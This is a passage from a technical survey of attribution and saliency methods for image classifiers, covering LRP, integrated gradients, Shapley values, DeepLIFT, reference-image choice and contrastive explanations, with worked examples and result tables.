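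Another response, *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022), questions the test with random weights. It observes that features irrelevant before randomisation tend to remain irrelevant afterwards. In its examples, the outline of a fish and the contours of fingers still carry relevance when the weights are random. A correct heatmap should then change only to a limited extent, and a less faithful one could do better on the test. This is a good reason not to treat similarity after randomisation as proof of failure, but it does not explain why two classes should get nearly the same heatmap in a trained network, and it does not address the mathematical argument.

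The problem persists in newer methods. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) introduces SplitLRP, which splits the network into two parts before applying LRP. In the paper's test, replacing the weights of the last three feed-forward layers of VGG-16 left the pixel ranking practically unchanged, with a correlation of about 1.00. The paper acknowledges that such tests are disputed and uses this one only as a complementary check.

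*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) argues that these heatmaps represent the input information used in the decision rather than scores for the inputs. If so, they may still help locate what a network has processed, but adding up their values as parts of a class score would not be valid.

In 2022, Arras and colleagues claimed that deep Taylor decomposition does not suffer from these problems. Sixt and Landgraf repeated their study and took it as an example of how hard it is to judge explanations by experiment.

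LRP is supposed to find how the score for "Persian cat" divides among the pixels, but a heatmap that would be the same for "spaniel" does not show this. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* suggests that attribution methods fail when people use them to answer questions they were not designed to answer. That explanation fits the misreading of gradients as shares, but not this failure of LRP.

### Evidence inside and outside the object

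Where the shares depend on the class, they provide two things that gradients do not. The first is signed evidence, because a negative share, unlike a negative derivative, means that the pixel's current value counts against the class. The positive-weights rule does not provide this, because it assumes, as Montavon and colleagues put it, that the model is free of contradictory evidence.

Shares can also be summed over regions. If the shares of the pixels in a rooster's comb add up to 2 out of a score of 5, the comb supplied 40% of the score under the propagation rule used. Squared sensitivities cannot give such a fraction, because they do not divide the score among pixels.

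Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015), in *Analyzing Classifiers*, used this to measure how much two classifiers rely on the background. They took photographs from PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection with 20 kinds of objects and a box drawn around each object, and calculated

μ = average relevance per pixel outside the box / average relevance per pixel inside the box

A high μ means that the classifier relies heavily on context. Because μ compares averages, it can be low even when the background supplies much of the total. If the box covers a third of the image and μ is ½, the object and background have equal totals. The box is also only a rough outline of the object. For example, a box around an aeroplane taking off at an angle contains a lot of sky.

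One classifier was a neural network. The other used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises small patches from the whole image and passes the summary to a linear classifier. The Fisher vector classifier generally relied more on context than the neural network did, especially for boats, aeroplanes and indoor objects such as chairs and sofas. The table gives both classifiers' average precision (100% is perfect) for three classes that Bach and colleagues examined in detail.

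| Class | Fisher vectors | Neural network | Main evidence for Fisher vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheep | 49.6% | 74.0% | Texture of the wool |
| Boat | 70.9% | 77.2% | Water below the boat |
| Horse | 80.5% | 81.6% | Copyright tag in the corner |

The Fisher-vector classifier and the neural network were almost equally accurate on horses, so one could not tell from the test results that the Fisher-vector classifier was using a copyright tag. Removing the tag from an image completely changed that classifier's heatmap but not the neural network's. In one sheep photograph, the grass had positive relevance for the Fisher-vector classifier, meaning it counted in favour of "sheep", and a human face had negative relevance, meaning it counted against.

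*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) attributes such biases to the small, uniform training set, in which certain objects also tend to appear together. The neural network had an advantage because it was first trained on ImageNet, which has separate labels for several kinds of cat, while PASCAL VOC has only one.

The findings about water and copyright tags are convincing because they recur in heatmaps averaged over many images. The exact values of μ deserve less trust because they depend on the method. In the two-pixel network, if pixel 1 is the object and pixel 2 the background, μ is ½ under the basic rule and 2 under the positive-weights rule. For the Fisher vectors, Bach and colleagues used the epsilon rule with ε = 100, which does not conserve the score but gave the best heatmaps in their tests. They also spread the relevance of each patch evenly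 over its pixels, so when a patch crosses the edge of the box, some of the object's relevance goes to the background. For the neural network they used both the epsilon and the alpha-beta rule, and differences in method could explain part of the gap between the two classifiers.

### Versions for transformers

Many current image classifiers are transformers, which divide an image into patches and repeatedly update the description of each patch with information from the others. The attention mechanism computes weights that determine how much each patch takes from every other patch. These attention weights depend on the image, unlike the weights fixed by training, so when the network multiplies them by the patch descriptions, both factors come from the input.

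The basic rule was not designed for such products. For the score x₁ × x₂ and the image (1, 1), both derivatives are 1, so gradient times input gives each pixel a share of 1, and the shares add up to 2 instead of the score of 1. Treating x₁ as a fixed weight gives the whole score to x₂, while halving both derivatives gives each pixel ½. Both methods satisfy conservation, so conservation alone doesn't determine which to use, as was also true of the rules for older networks.

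An early adaptation, *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019), used LRP to measure the relevance of attention heads, the parallel components of an attention layer, but did not trace relevance back to the input. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), a 2022 version by Ali and colleagues applied LRP rules inside the attention blocks, but early implementations left out the feed-forward blocks between them. The 2025 paper handles those blocks with the rule from the original method, which passes a share unchanged through a unit's non-linear step.

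AttnLRP, which Reduan Achtibat and colleagues published in 2024, extends the rules to attention. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) describes an efficient formulation that closely follows it:

share = input × modified gradient

The backward pass is the usual one except for small changes at the non-linear steps, the attention layers and the normalisation layers, which rescale the numbers between blocks. It therefore takes about as much computation as a gradient, and a modified form of the close relationship between shares and sensitivities in ReLU networks also holds here.

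The same paper then estimates sensitivities by averaging the absolute shares over many inputs, as a substitute for the average squared derivative. For a single input, this estimate could be badly wrong, since a feature with the value 0 gets no share however sensitive the score is to it. Averaging reduces this problem, but features with large values can still seem more influential than they are.

Two other recent papers deal with what the rules cover. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) argues that versions for transformers have neglected positional attribution, the relevance due to the position of a patch or word rather than its content. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) aims to make LRP independent of the architecture. Its method, DynamicLRP, works on the individual operations that software libraries already record to compute gradients, so developers need not write rules for each new type of layer.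 When an operation cannot yet divide its share, the program stores a "promise" and completes the division later in the backward pass.

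## How the choice of reference image changes the shares

Relevance propagation divides the whole score f(x) among the pixels, but Bach and colleagues wanted to explain the score relative to the state of greatest uncertainty, which for a yes-or-no classifier is a score of 0. If an image r has that score, f(x) − f(r) equals f(x), so dividing the difference is the same as dividing the score. The comparison with r still affects each pixel's share, even though f(r) drops out of the formula.

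### Many images have a score of zero

The classifier 3x₁ + x₂ − 2x₃ gives the image (0, 4, 1) a score of 2. The table compares this image with three reference images that score 0. Each pixel's share is its weight times the difference between its values in the two images.

| Reference | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 4 | −2 | 2 |
| (0, 2, 1) | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
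| (0, 3.6, 1.8) | 0 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 2 |

Pixel 3 counts against the class in the first row, has no effect in the second and counts for the class in the third. It counts for the class in the third row because the reference there has more of the unwanted feature than the image does. Bach and colleagues recommend a reference close to the image, because a Taylor expansion is more accurate over short distances. The third reference is the closest possible if pixel values can't be negative. But for a linear classifier the expansion is exact at any distance, so accuracy is no reason to prefer the third reference.

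With more than two classes, adding 5 to every class score leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so a score of 0 doesn't indicate uncertainty. *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients* (2022) instead proposes a reference that maximizes entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a reference image that not only has a low score but also contains no signal, such as a black image. They point out that a tiny, carefully designed change to a photograph of a microscope can produce an image with a score of 0 for "elephant". If that image were the reference for a photograph of an elephant, the shares would partly describe the microscope.

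### The reference hidden in the zero point

Relative to black, the image (0, 4, 1) has shares of 0, 4 and −2. Relative to the uniform grey (1, 1, 1), its shares are −3, 3 and 0, as calculated earlier. Pixel 1 counts against the class in this second comparison because the grey image contains some of its feature and this image contains none. Pixel 3 has the same value in both images, so its share is 0.

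Someone who would rather not choose a reference might simply read the shares off the formula, one term per pixel. But the terms depend on which brightness the computer stores as 0. Suppose the developers subtract 1 from every pixel value before the classifier receives it, and call the results y₁, y₂ and y₃. The same classifier then has the formula

f = 3y₁ + y₂ − 2y₃ + 2

The image is now (−1, 3, 0) and the terms are −3, 3 and 0, the same as the shares relative to grey. The constant 2 is the grey image's score. Dividing the formula into terms therefore compares the image with whichever image the zeros represent.

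*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* includes tests on images of handwritten digits, rescaled so that the background had the value −1 and the strokes had the value 1. An image of zeros was therefore mid-grey rather than blank. The paper notes that gradient times input and relevance propagation can be interpreted as using zero as their reference, a choice it calls "reasonable, although arbitrary".

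### Integrated gradients

Once someone has chosen a reference, the difference still has to be divided. Integrated gradients does this by gradually changing the reference r into the image x and adding up the effect of each pixel on the way:

shareᵢ = (xᵢ − rᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (r + α(x − r)) dα

The number α runs from 0 at the reference to 1 at the image. If the reference is black, the images in between are dimmed copies of the original image. The integral is the average of the derivative with respect to pixel i over these copies, and the formula multiplies it by the pixel's change from the reference to the image.

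With the score (x₁ + x₂)³, the image (5, 1) and a black reference, the image at stage α is (5α, α), where both derivatives are 3 × (6α)² = 108α². Each derivative averages 36 over all stages. The shares are therefore 5 × 36 = 180 and 1 × 36 = 36, which add up to the full score of 216.

For a deep network, Sundararajan and colleagues replace the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 stages. They advise users to check that the shares add up to roughly f(x) − f(r), and to use more stages if they don't.

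### Shapley values

The Shapley value also needs a way of evaluating the network when only some of the pixels are present. The simplest is to take the present pixels from the image and the others from the reference. Let v(S) be the resulting score when the pixels in the set S are present. With n pixels in total, the share of pixel i is

shareᵢ = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain i. The factor in front of the brackets is the fraction of all orderings of the pixels in which exactly the pixels in S come before i.

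For (x₁ + x₂)³ and the image (5, 1), the score is 0 with no pixels, 125 with pixel 1 alone, 1 with pixel 2 alone, and 216 with both. Pixel 1 adds 125 if it comes first and 215 if it comes second, for an average of 170. Pixel 2 adds 1 if it comes first and 91 if it comes second, for an average of 46. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) uses this example to show that the two methods can disagree even with the same reference.

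Integrated gradients and the Shapley value can disagree by more than this. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a score equal to the smaller of x₁ and x₂, for the image (1, 3). As both pixels brighten in proportion, pixel 1 is always the smaller, so integrated gradients gives it the whole score of 1. The Shapley value gives each pixel ½, because whichever pixel is added second raises the score from 0 to 1. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective".

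For photographs, the amount of computation also matters. The pixels of a 100 by 100 image can be ordered in 10,000 factorial ways, and evaluating just one ordering takes 10,000 runs of the network.

### What the axioms settle

Supporters of the Shapley value often cite a proof that it is the only method with four properties:

- The shares satisfy completeness, which game theorists call efficiency.
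- A pixel that never affects the outcome gets no share.
- Pixels with interchangeable roles get equal shares.
- The shares for a sum of two functions are the sums of the shares for each.

The proof concerns games in which a player either takes part or doesn't. Pixels can also be partly bright, and Sundararajan and Najmi note that infinitely many methods have all four properties for such inputs. Integrated gradients is one of them.

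Choosing between the two methods requires further axioms. Under demand monotonicity, if brightening a pixel never lowers the score, it should not lower that pixel's share. Integrated gradients violates this axiom. If the score is the smaller of x₁ and x₂, raising pixel 1 from 1 to 4 in the image (1, 3) reduces its share from 1 to 0, because pixel 2 is now the smaller. Its Shapley value rises from ½ to 1½. Under proportionality, if the score depends only on the sum of the pixel values and the reference is zero, the shares must be proportional to the pixel values. For pixel values of 5 and 1, the integrated gradients shares of 180 and 36 satisfy this axiom, but the Shapley values of 170 and 46 do not.

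Sundararajan and Najmi prove that, under some technical conditions, adding demand monotonicity singles out the Shapley value with a fixed reference, and adding proportionality singles out integrated gradients. Both proofs also require the shares to stay the same when the image and reference are converted together to different units or a different zero point. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) examines other sets of axioms for integrated gradients. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, such results strengthen the case for the method but still rest on assumptions, since each proof considers only a class of methods chosen in advance.

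Both methods also satisfy implementation invariance, so two networks that give every image the same score get the same shares. Networks A and B both compute the smaller of 1 and x₁ + x₂. With a black reference, both methods give each pixel of the image (1, 1) a share of ½ in either network. Sundararajan and colleagues consider this invariance essential because training can arrive at different weights that compute the same function.

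### DeepLIFT

Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje introduced DeepLIFT in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017). It runs the network on both the image and the reference, then passes the difference between the two scores backwards. In its simplest version, each non-linear unit uses the change in its output divided by the change in its input, instead of the slope used in ordinary backpropagation.

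This solves the saturation problem described earlier, where f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x) has a slope of 0 at x = 2. Between the reference x = 0 and the image x = 2, the hidden unit's input falls from 1 to −1 and its output falls from 1 to 0, so the ratio of output change to input change is ½. Multiplying this ratio by the two weights of −1 and by the change of 2 in x gives x a share of 1, which is the whole difference in f.

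*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* finds that DeepLIFT usually approximates integrated gradients well and is faster. The approximation is poor in networks that multiply signals together, where this version of DeepLIFT can even violate completeness. This version also lacks implementation invariance.

### Why black pixels disappear

A pixel with the same value in the image and the reference gets no share from any of these methods. Integrated gradients multiplies the pixel's average derivative by the difference between the two values, which is 0, and for the Shapley value, replacing the pixel with its reference value changes nothing. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives the example of a photograph of a black camera. The camera's black pixels very likely helped the network recognise it, but they get no share when the reference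 is black.

The problem is serious in medicine. *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training* (2020) rejects a black reference for photographs of skin because dark colour is strongly associated with melanoma. That reference would give almost no importance to the lesion a doctor would want to know about.

The zero is correct, because a black camera's pixels are the same in the photograph and the black reference, so they can't account for the difference in score. But the question it answers is unhelpful. A white reference would give those pixels a share, but would give a white camera's pixels zero. *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients* lists an alternative that avoids this by replacing every pixel with the value furthest from its own. Each photograph then has a different reference, which makes shares harder to compare between photographs.

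### Averaging over many references

Another solution is to average the shares over many references. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) does this with integrated gradients, using images from a dataset as references, and says this avoids forcing any particular pixel value to be unimportant. That is true of deep networks in general but not of linear classifiers, for which the average of the shares equals the shares relative to the average reference. For example, if half the references are black and half are white, a mid-grey pixel gets a share of zero from a linear classifier.

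*Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) finds that averaging over references made of random noise improves the heatmaps somewhat, but points out that noise, like a black image, is unlike the images the network was trained on.

Merrick and Taly (2019) show in *The Explanation Game* that an average can also hide a feature's effects. In one example, a model predicted 210 bicycle rentals for a certain hour. The hour of the day had an average share of only 3 rentals when this prediction was compared with those for the other hours in the data. But in more than 60% of the individual comparisons, it had the largest share of any feature. It raised the prediction relative to some hours and lowered it relative to others, and these effects nearly cancelled out. An average over only 100 references was also very uncertain, with a 95% confidence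 interval from −36 to 15. Merrick and Taly recommend examining the spread of the shares before relying on the mean.

The average score may also be one that no image has. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) interprets Shapley values as explaining why the score was f(x) rather than the average. If half the images score 0 and half score 10, the foil is 5, which no image has.

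### Choosing a reference to fit the question

Many methods are designed to use a neutral reference. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) describes DeepLIFT's reference as a "typical uninformative background value". Merrick and Taly argue that users should instead choose a reference that fits the contrast they have in mind. A student who asks why a program graded an essay B+ probably wants a comparison with essays that got an A−, not with every essay in the class.

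The paper's main example is a model that predicts whether a borrower will default. The model gave a high-income applicant a score of 0.28, high enough for rejection. The table shows how much each feature raised this score relative to two groups of applicants.

| | All applicants | Accepted applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of the group | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Recently opened accounts | 0.10 | 0.11 |
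| Address | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Debt-to-income ratio | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Credit score | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Income | 0.00 | 0.02 |

Recently opened accounts rank first in both comparisons, but only the comparison with accepted applicants shows that the debt-to-income ratio, credit score and income also played a part. A rejected applicant will usually want that comparison. Sundararajan and Najmi add that the reference can have the same age as the applicant, so that age gets no share and the explanation covers only what the applicant can change.

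This advice is harder to follow for photographs. In a table of loans, the third column means the same thing for every applicant, but a pixel that shows a crow's beak may show sky in a photograph of a magpie. The advice works better if the images are aligned. For example, the reference for a handwritten 3 could be an 8 of the same size and in the same position. The blank paper where the 8 has its two extra strokes could then get a share.

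A poorly chosen group of references can dominate the result. Merrick and Taly examined a prediction of whether a person earned more than $50,000, using references whose features they drew at random from the whole range of possible values. Capital gains received nearly all of the difference, although the person had none and neither did over 90% of people in the data. Almost every random reference did have capital gains, so the shares mostly described how the person differed from kinds of people who are rare in the data. References made of random pixels could mislead in a similar way.

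### Filling in missing features or intervening on them

Averaging over a dataset leaves another choice for Shapley values. When some features are missing, one can fill them in with values that fit the ones that are present:

v(S) = average of f(X) over inputs X that match x on the features in S

Alternatively, one can intervene, keeping the present features fixed and taking the missing ones from a reference R chosen without regard to them:

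v(S) = average of f(features in S from x, all others from R)

The first version gives conditional Shapley values, and the second gives marginal or interventional ones.

Merrick and Taly show the difference with a model that recommends all male applicants for a job moving furniture and rejects everyone else. In their data, 90% of applicants are men, and every applicant who is good at lifting is a man. A man who is good at lifting scores 1, which is 0.1 above the average. Intervening attributes the whole 0.1 to being male. Filling in the missing features attributes 0.05 to being male and 0.05 to being good at lifting, because being good at lifting implies that the applicant is a man and so also raises the expected score to 1. This split makes the model look less biased than it is.

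Someone who wants to know which features the model uses should therefore intervene, even though this tests unrealistic combinations. Filling in removed features, for example by using a generative model to infill a removed region, shows which features carry information about the outcome. *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) similarly recommends the marginal version for explaining a model and the conditional version for explaining the larger system in which it operates. It reserves "interventional" for a third version, which accounts for how the features cause one another.

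Filling in pixels also requires knowing which values occur together, but few training images match a photograph on more than a handful of pixels. Sundararajan and Najmi show that if every feature value occurs only once in the data, filling in from matching examples in the raw data gives all features equal shares, whatever the model. They also trained a linear model of diabetes that ignored seven of its ten inputs, and filling in values conditionally still gave those seven non-zero shares.

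Both versions are still used. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the conditional version standard, while *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* (2022) uses the interventional one. The name SHAP, which the 2017 paper gave to its Shapley values, doesn't identify the version used. Merrick and Taly describe the program TreeSHAP as conditional, but the 2022 paper, citing a later publication on the same program, describes it as interventional.

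### Is decomposition contrastive explanation under another name?

If every division of a score involves a reference, the decompositional question could be just a contrastive question with an unstated foil. Merrick and Taly come close to this view, since they interpret shares as contrastive explanations relative to the references.

The claim is right about the total, because "Why is the score 2 rather than 0?" compares two images, and running the network on both gives the difference. For an additive function, it is also right about the shares, because resetting a pixel to its reference value would change the score by exactly that pixel's share.

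When pixels interact, the foil alone does not determine the shares. If the score is the smaller of x₁ and x₂ and the image is (1, 3), integrated gradients and the Shapley value both explain why the score is 1 rather than 0, with the same black image as the foil. Integrated gradients gives the shares 1 and 0, while the Shapley value gives ½ and ½. Resetting either pixel alone to black lowers the score by 1, so neither pair of shares matches the effects of the two edits. A more precise choice of foil could not resolve the disagreement between the methods, because the foil is already a specific image.

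A defender of the claim could reasonably reply that the Shapley value consists only of contrasts. Binder describes it as an exhaustive series of occlusion differences, and one can check each of them by running the network. Integrated gradients averages sensitivities, which are answers to questions about small changes. But both methods also need a rule for averaging. The Shapley value gives equal weight to every order of adding the pixels, and integrated gradients considers only images on the straight line from the reference.

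## Why one class rather than another

Shares relative to a reference compare two images. Someone who asks why a network answered "beagle" rather than "English foxhound" wants a different comparison, between the scores of two classes for the same image:

d(x) = f_A(x) − f_B(x)

In this example, the image is (1, 1), and the scores are 5x₁ + 2x₂ for class A and 5x₁ − x₂ for class B. The table gives the shares relative to a black image.

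| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of A's score | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Share of B's score | 5 | −1 | 4 |
| Share of the difference | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Pixel 1 contributes most to A's score but nothing to A's lead over B, because it adds just as much to B's score. A heatmap for A alone would highlight pixel 1, much as a list of the features that support "crow" would include a beak that magpies also have.

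For gradient times input, integrated gradients and Shapley values, an input's share of the difference between two class scores equals the difference between its shares of each score, so subtracting one class's heatmap from the other's is enough to explain the difference. This works only if the subtraction comes before any rescaling or removal of signs. In this example, the absolute sensitivities are 5 and 2 for A and 5 and 1 for B, so subtracting them would give 0 and 1 instead of 0 and 3.

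### Four kinds of question

One can ask how a difference between two scores would change if the pixels changed, or how it divides among the pixels, just as one can for a single score. This makes four kinds of question. For the image (1, 1), each of these classifiers' sensitivities equals the corresponding share because every pixel value is 1. For the image (1, 0), where both classes score 5, the four questions have different answers.

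| Question | Answer for the image (1, 0) | A method that answers it |
|---|---|---|
| Which changes would raise A's score? | One more unit of pixel 1 adds 5, and one of pixel 2 adds 2 | Gradient heatmap |
| How does A's score divide? | All 5 come from pixel 1 | Relevance propagation |
| Which changes would put A ahead of B? | One more unit of pixel 2 gives A a lead of 3, and pixel 1 makes no difference | Swapping regions between photographs |
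| How does A's lead over B divide? | There is no lead, and both shares are 0 | Integrated gradients of the difference |

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual-based Saliency Map*, also address the third question by perturbing the image. Participants in their user study were significantly more confident with the resulting heatmaps than with standard ones, but they may not have understood the network better.

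### Probabilities already compare classes

With two classes, the probability of A depends only on the difference between the scores:

p_A = 1 / (1 + e^(−(f_A − f_B)))

For the image (1, 1), the two scores differ by 3 and the probability is 95%. Brightening pixel 1 raises both scores equally, so the probability stays at 95%. A heatmap of the raw score's gradient marks pixel 1 most strongly, while a heatmap of the probability's gradient leaves it blank. Simonyan and colleagues avoided the probability because it also rises when the other classes' scores fall, but this same property is the reason to use it for contrasting classes.

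With more classes, the gradient of the probability is

∂p_A/∂xᵢ = p_A (1 − p_A) × [∂f_A/∂xᵢ − Σ αₛ ∂fₛ/∂xᵢ]

where the sum runs over all classes s other than A, and αₛ is the fraction of the remaining probability, 1 − p_A, that belongs to class s. Wang and Wang (2022), in *Why Not Other Classes?*, call the expression in brackets the weighted contrast. The factor in front is the same for every pixel, so it affects the strength of the heatmap but not its pattern.

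The weights matter once there is a third class. Suppose class C has the score x₂, which is 1 for the image (1, 1). The probability of class C is then about 0.2%.

| What A is compared with | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 2 |
| The plain average of B and C | 2.5 | 2 |
| B and C, weighted by probability | 0.24 | 2.91 |
| B only | 0 | 3 |

The plain average gives C as much influence as B, which puts pixel 1 back in first place. The weighted contrast gives nearly the same result as comparing with B alone.

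Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025) repeated Wang and Wang's experiments in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*. In one, they changed each pixel value by at most 0.003, on a scale from 0 to 1, in the direction each explanation indicated. Following the gradient of the raw score mainly raised that score, while following the weighted contrast raised the probability and the accuracy. This agrees with the original results and with the formula.

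A second experiment used bird photographs whose second most likely class had a probability above 10%. Eriksson and colleagues kept only the regions that a Grad-CAM heatmap marked as evidence for one of the top two classes, or only those marked as evidence against it, and blurred the rest. The table gives the average probability of that class relative to the other.

| | Most likely class | Second most likely class |
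|---|---|---|
| Original image | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| Evidence for the class, ordinary heatmap | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| Evidence for the class, weighted contrast | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| Evidence against the class, ordinary heatmap | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| Evidence against the class, weighted contrast | 0.27 | 0.20 |

The weighted contrast was clearly better at finding what separates two likely classes. But Eriksson and colleagues could not reproduce the look of the original heatmaps. Their heatmaps had much larger areas of negative evidence, presumably because of undocumented differences in how the two groups drew them.

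### Contrastive relevance propagation

Relevance propagation needs a different remedy, since its heatmaps for two classes can be almost identical. *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* attributes this similarity to inactive units and to pooling steps that pass on only the largest of several values. Both limit which pixels can receive relevance, and they do so in the same way whichever class the backward pass starts from. In a photograph of a zebra and an elephant, the ordinary heatmap for either class marked both animals.

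The paper's contrastive version runs relevance propagation twice. The first run starts with the score of the target class, say "zebra". The second starts with the same total score but represents "not zebra", either by spreading that score evenly over all other classes or by reversing the signs of the weights that lead into the zebra score. The method then subtracts the second relevance map from the first and replaces negative values with 0, which leaves only the zebra in the map for the zebra photograph.

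For the two-pixel image, the positive-weights rule first divides A's score of 7 into 5 for pixel 1 and 2 for pixel 2. The second run assigns the same 7 to class B, whose only positive term comes from pixel 1, so the shares are 7 and 0. Subtracting these from the first shares gives −2 and 2, and the method replaces the negative value with 0. It correctly marks pixel 2, but the remaining 2 is neither A's score nor A's lead of 3. Both runs start with the same total, so the differences always add up to 0 before the method discards the negative ones. The values that remain are not a division of any score.

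Spreading the total evenly has the same weakness as the plain average above. *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2019) gives a small example in which the deductions for the other classes cancel the right input's relevance and leave relevance on a wrong input.

To test the contrastive version, its developers replaced a 9-by-9-pixel patch around the highest point of each heatmap with average values. They then measured how far the activation for the correct class fell across ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. The methods they compared included guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative signals during the backward pass.

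| Method | AlexNet | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
| Random position | 0.077 | 0.081 |
| Gradient | 0.172 | 0.376 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.184 | 0.448 |
| Relevance propagation | 0.162 | 0.371 |
| Contrastive, other classes | 0.209 | 0.384 |
| Contrastive, reversed weights | 0.203 | 0.391 |

On VGG16 the contrastive versions barely improve on ordinary relevance propagation. Guided backpropagation does better than both, even though, according to the same paper, it does not distinguish between classes at all. This is probably because the test measures only the target class's score. In the two-pixel image, removing pixel 1 lowers A's score by 5 and removing pixel 2 lowers it by 2, so a perfect answer to "Why A rather than B?", which ranks pixel 2 first, would do worse on this test than an answer that ranks pixel 1 first.

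A second test checked whether the strongest parts of a heatmap lay inside the box around the object. The contrastive versions consistently did much better than ordinary relevance propagation, although guided backpropagation again beat them on VGG16 at some settings. By the paper's own account, explanations for similar classes still look similar, which is a serious limitation because people often ask about such classes.

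### Contrast as the cost of a different answer

*Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* starts from the loss, the quantity that training reduces. For a photograph that the network classifies as P, the method computes the loss as if the correct label were Q, passes its gradient back to the last convolutional layer, and uses the result to weight the feature maps as in Grad-CAM. The loss is −log p_Q, so its gradient is

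Σ pₛ ∇fₛ − ∇f_Q

where the sum runs over all classes. If the network is nearly certain of P, this is almost exactly ∇f_P − ∇f_Q, the gradient of the difference between the two scores.

When the question is why the network chose spoonbill rather than flamingo, the heatmap marks the neck, which is longer and S-shaped in flamingos. When the question is why it chose bull mastiff rather than boxer, the heatmap marks the snout. Q can also be the predicted class itself, in which case the heatmap shows what keeps the network from being certain. In a photograph of a bull mastiff with a cat, it marks the cat.

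The foil can also be a number. One network rated the quality of a compressed photograph of a lighthouse at 0.58. To explain why the score was not 0.75, the method marked distortions in the lighthouse. With a perfect 1 as the foil, it also marked the cliff and parts of the sky. These examples are plausible, but the paper's only evidence is pictures, and it does not measure whether the marked regions affect the network as claimed.

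### Contrasting groups first

If an image has several likely classes, subtracting all the others from each one can leave the maps as unclear as before. *Two-Stage Holistic and Contrastive Explanation of Image Classification* (Zhang, 2024) shows this with a photograph whose top classes are cello, violin, acoustic guitar, electric guitar and banjo. The paper then contrasts these classes in two stages. The first compares the two bowed instruments with the other three, and shows that the evidence for the two groups lies on different sides of the image. The second compares the classes within each group, and shows that the lower body favours "cello" over "violin", while the middle of the strings favours "violin".

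The groups are based on which classes the network confuses. A program records the network's top classes for many images and finds which ones tend to appear together. "Cello" and "violin" often do because both are plausible labels for the same object, whereas "cello" and "acoustic guitar" appear together mainly when both objects are in the picture.

The group tested its method by deleting the marked pixels and tracking the score P(cello) × (1 − P(violin)), which should fall quickly. On 10,000 ImageNet images, the two-stage method had the lowest average score for both networks tested, whether Grad-CAM or RISE produced the underlying heatmaps. Experts and laypeople were also better at matching two confusing labels to their heatmaps with this method. This result is more informative than greater confidence alone, because the participants' matches could be wrong. The deletion score is less informative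 if P(violin) starts near zero, because 1 − P(violin) then stays close to 1 unless P(violin) rises, and the score mostly measures the drop in P(cello).

### The taxonomy of Elisha and colleagues

*Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) sorts questions by whether they contrast classes, and adds a second distinction between single classes and groups of classes. Besides "Why a husky?" and "Why a husky and not a shih-tzu?", a user might ask "Why a dog?" or "Why a car and not a truck?" The taxonomy does not separate questions about changes from questions about division, so "Why a husky?" could still be either.

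The four proposed metrics are computed from the network's probabilities as the most strongly marked 10% to 90% of the pixels are turned black. The last three columns give results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Iterated integrated attributions (IIA) extends integrated gradients to several layers of the network.

| Question | What the metric averages during deletion | IIA | Grad-CAM | Integrated gradients |
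|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why a sports car and not a convertible? | Sports car's probability minus convertible's, after deleting what favours "convertible" | 25.1 | 22.6 | 13.5 |
| Why a sports car and not another car? | Half the sum of the drop for "sports car" and the average rise for other cars | 5.4 | 4.5 | 2.7 |
| Why a car? | Average drop over all car classes | 46.2 | 42.6 | 27.6 |
| Why a car and not a truck? | Half the sum of the average drop for cars and the average rise for trucks | 36.4 | 32.5 | 23.5 |

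Elisha and colleagues tested ten methods, counting IIA twice (once for each type of network), on three datasets and four architectures, two convolutional networks and two transformers. IIA came first on all four metrics throughout, but three of the paper's four authors had helped develop it, so an independent replication is desirable. IIA came only third on an older contrastive metric. Elisha and colleagues took this as a sign that the metric was flawed, but it could equally be a weakness of IIA.

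They also conclude from the higher scores in the last two rows that groups are easier to explain than single classes, but the formulas differ too much for this comparison. The first metric, for example, includes the lead that the sports car had before any deletion, while the others measure only changes. The third row's value of 46 is also hard to reconcile with its formula. If the scores are percentages, the average drop cannot exceed 20%, because each group has at least five classes and their probabilities add up to at most 100%.

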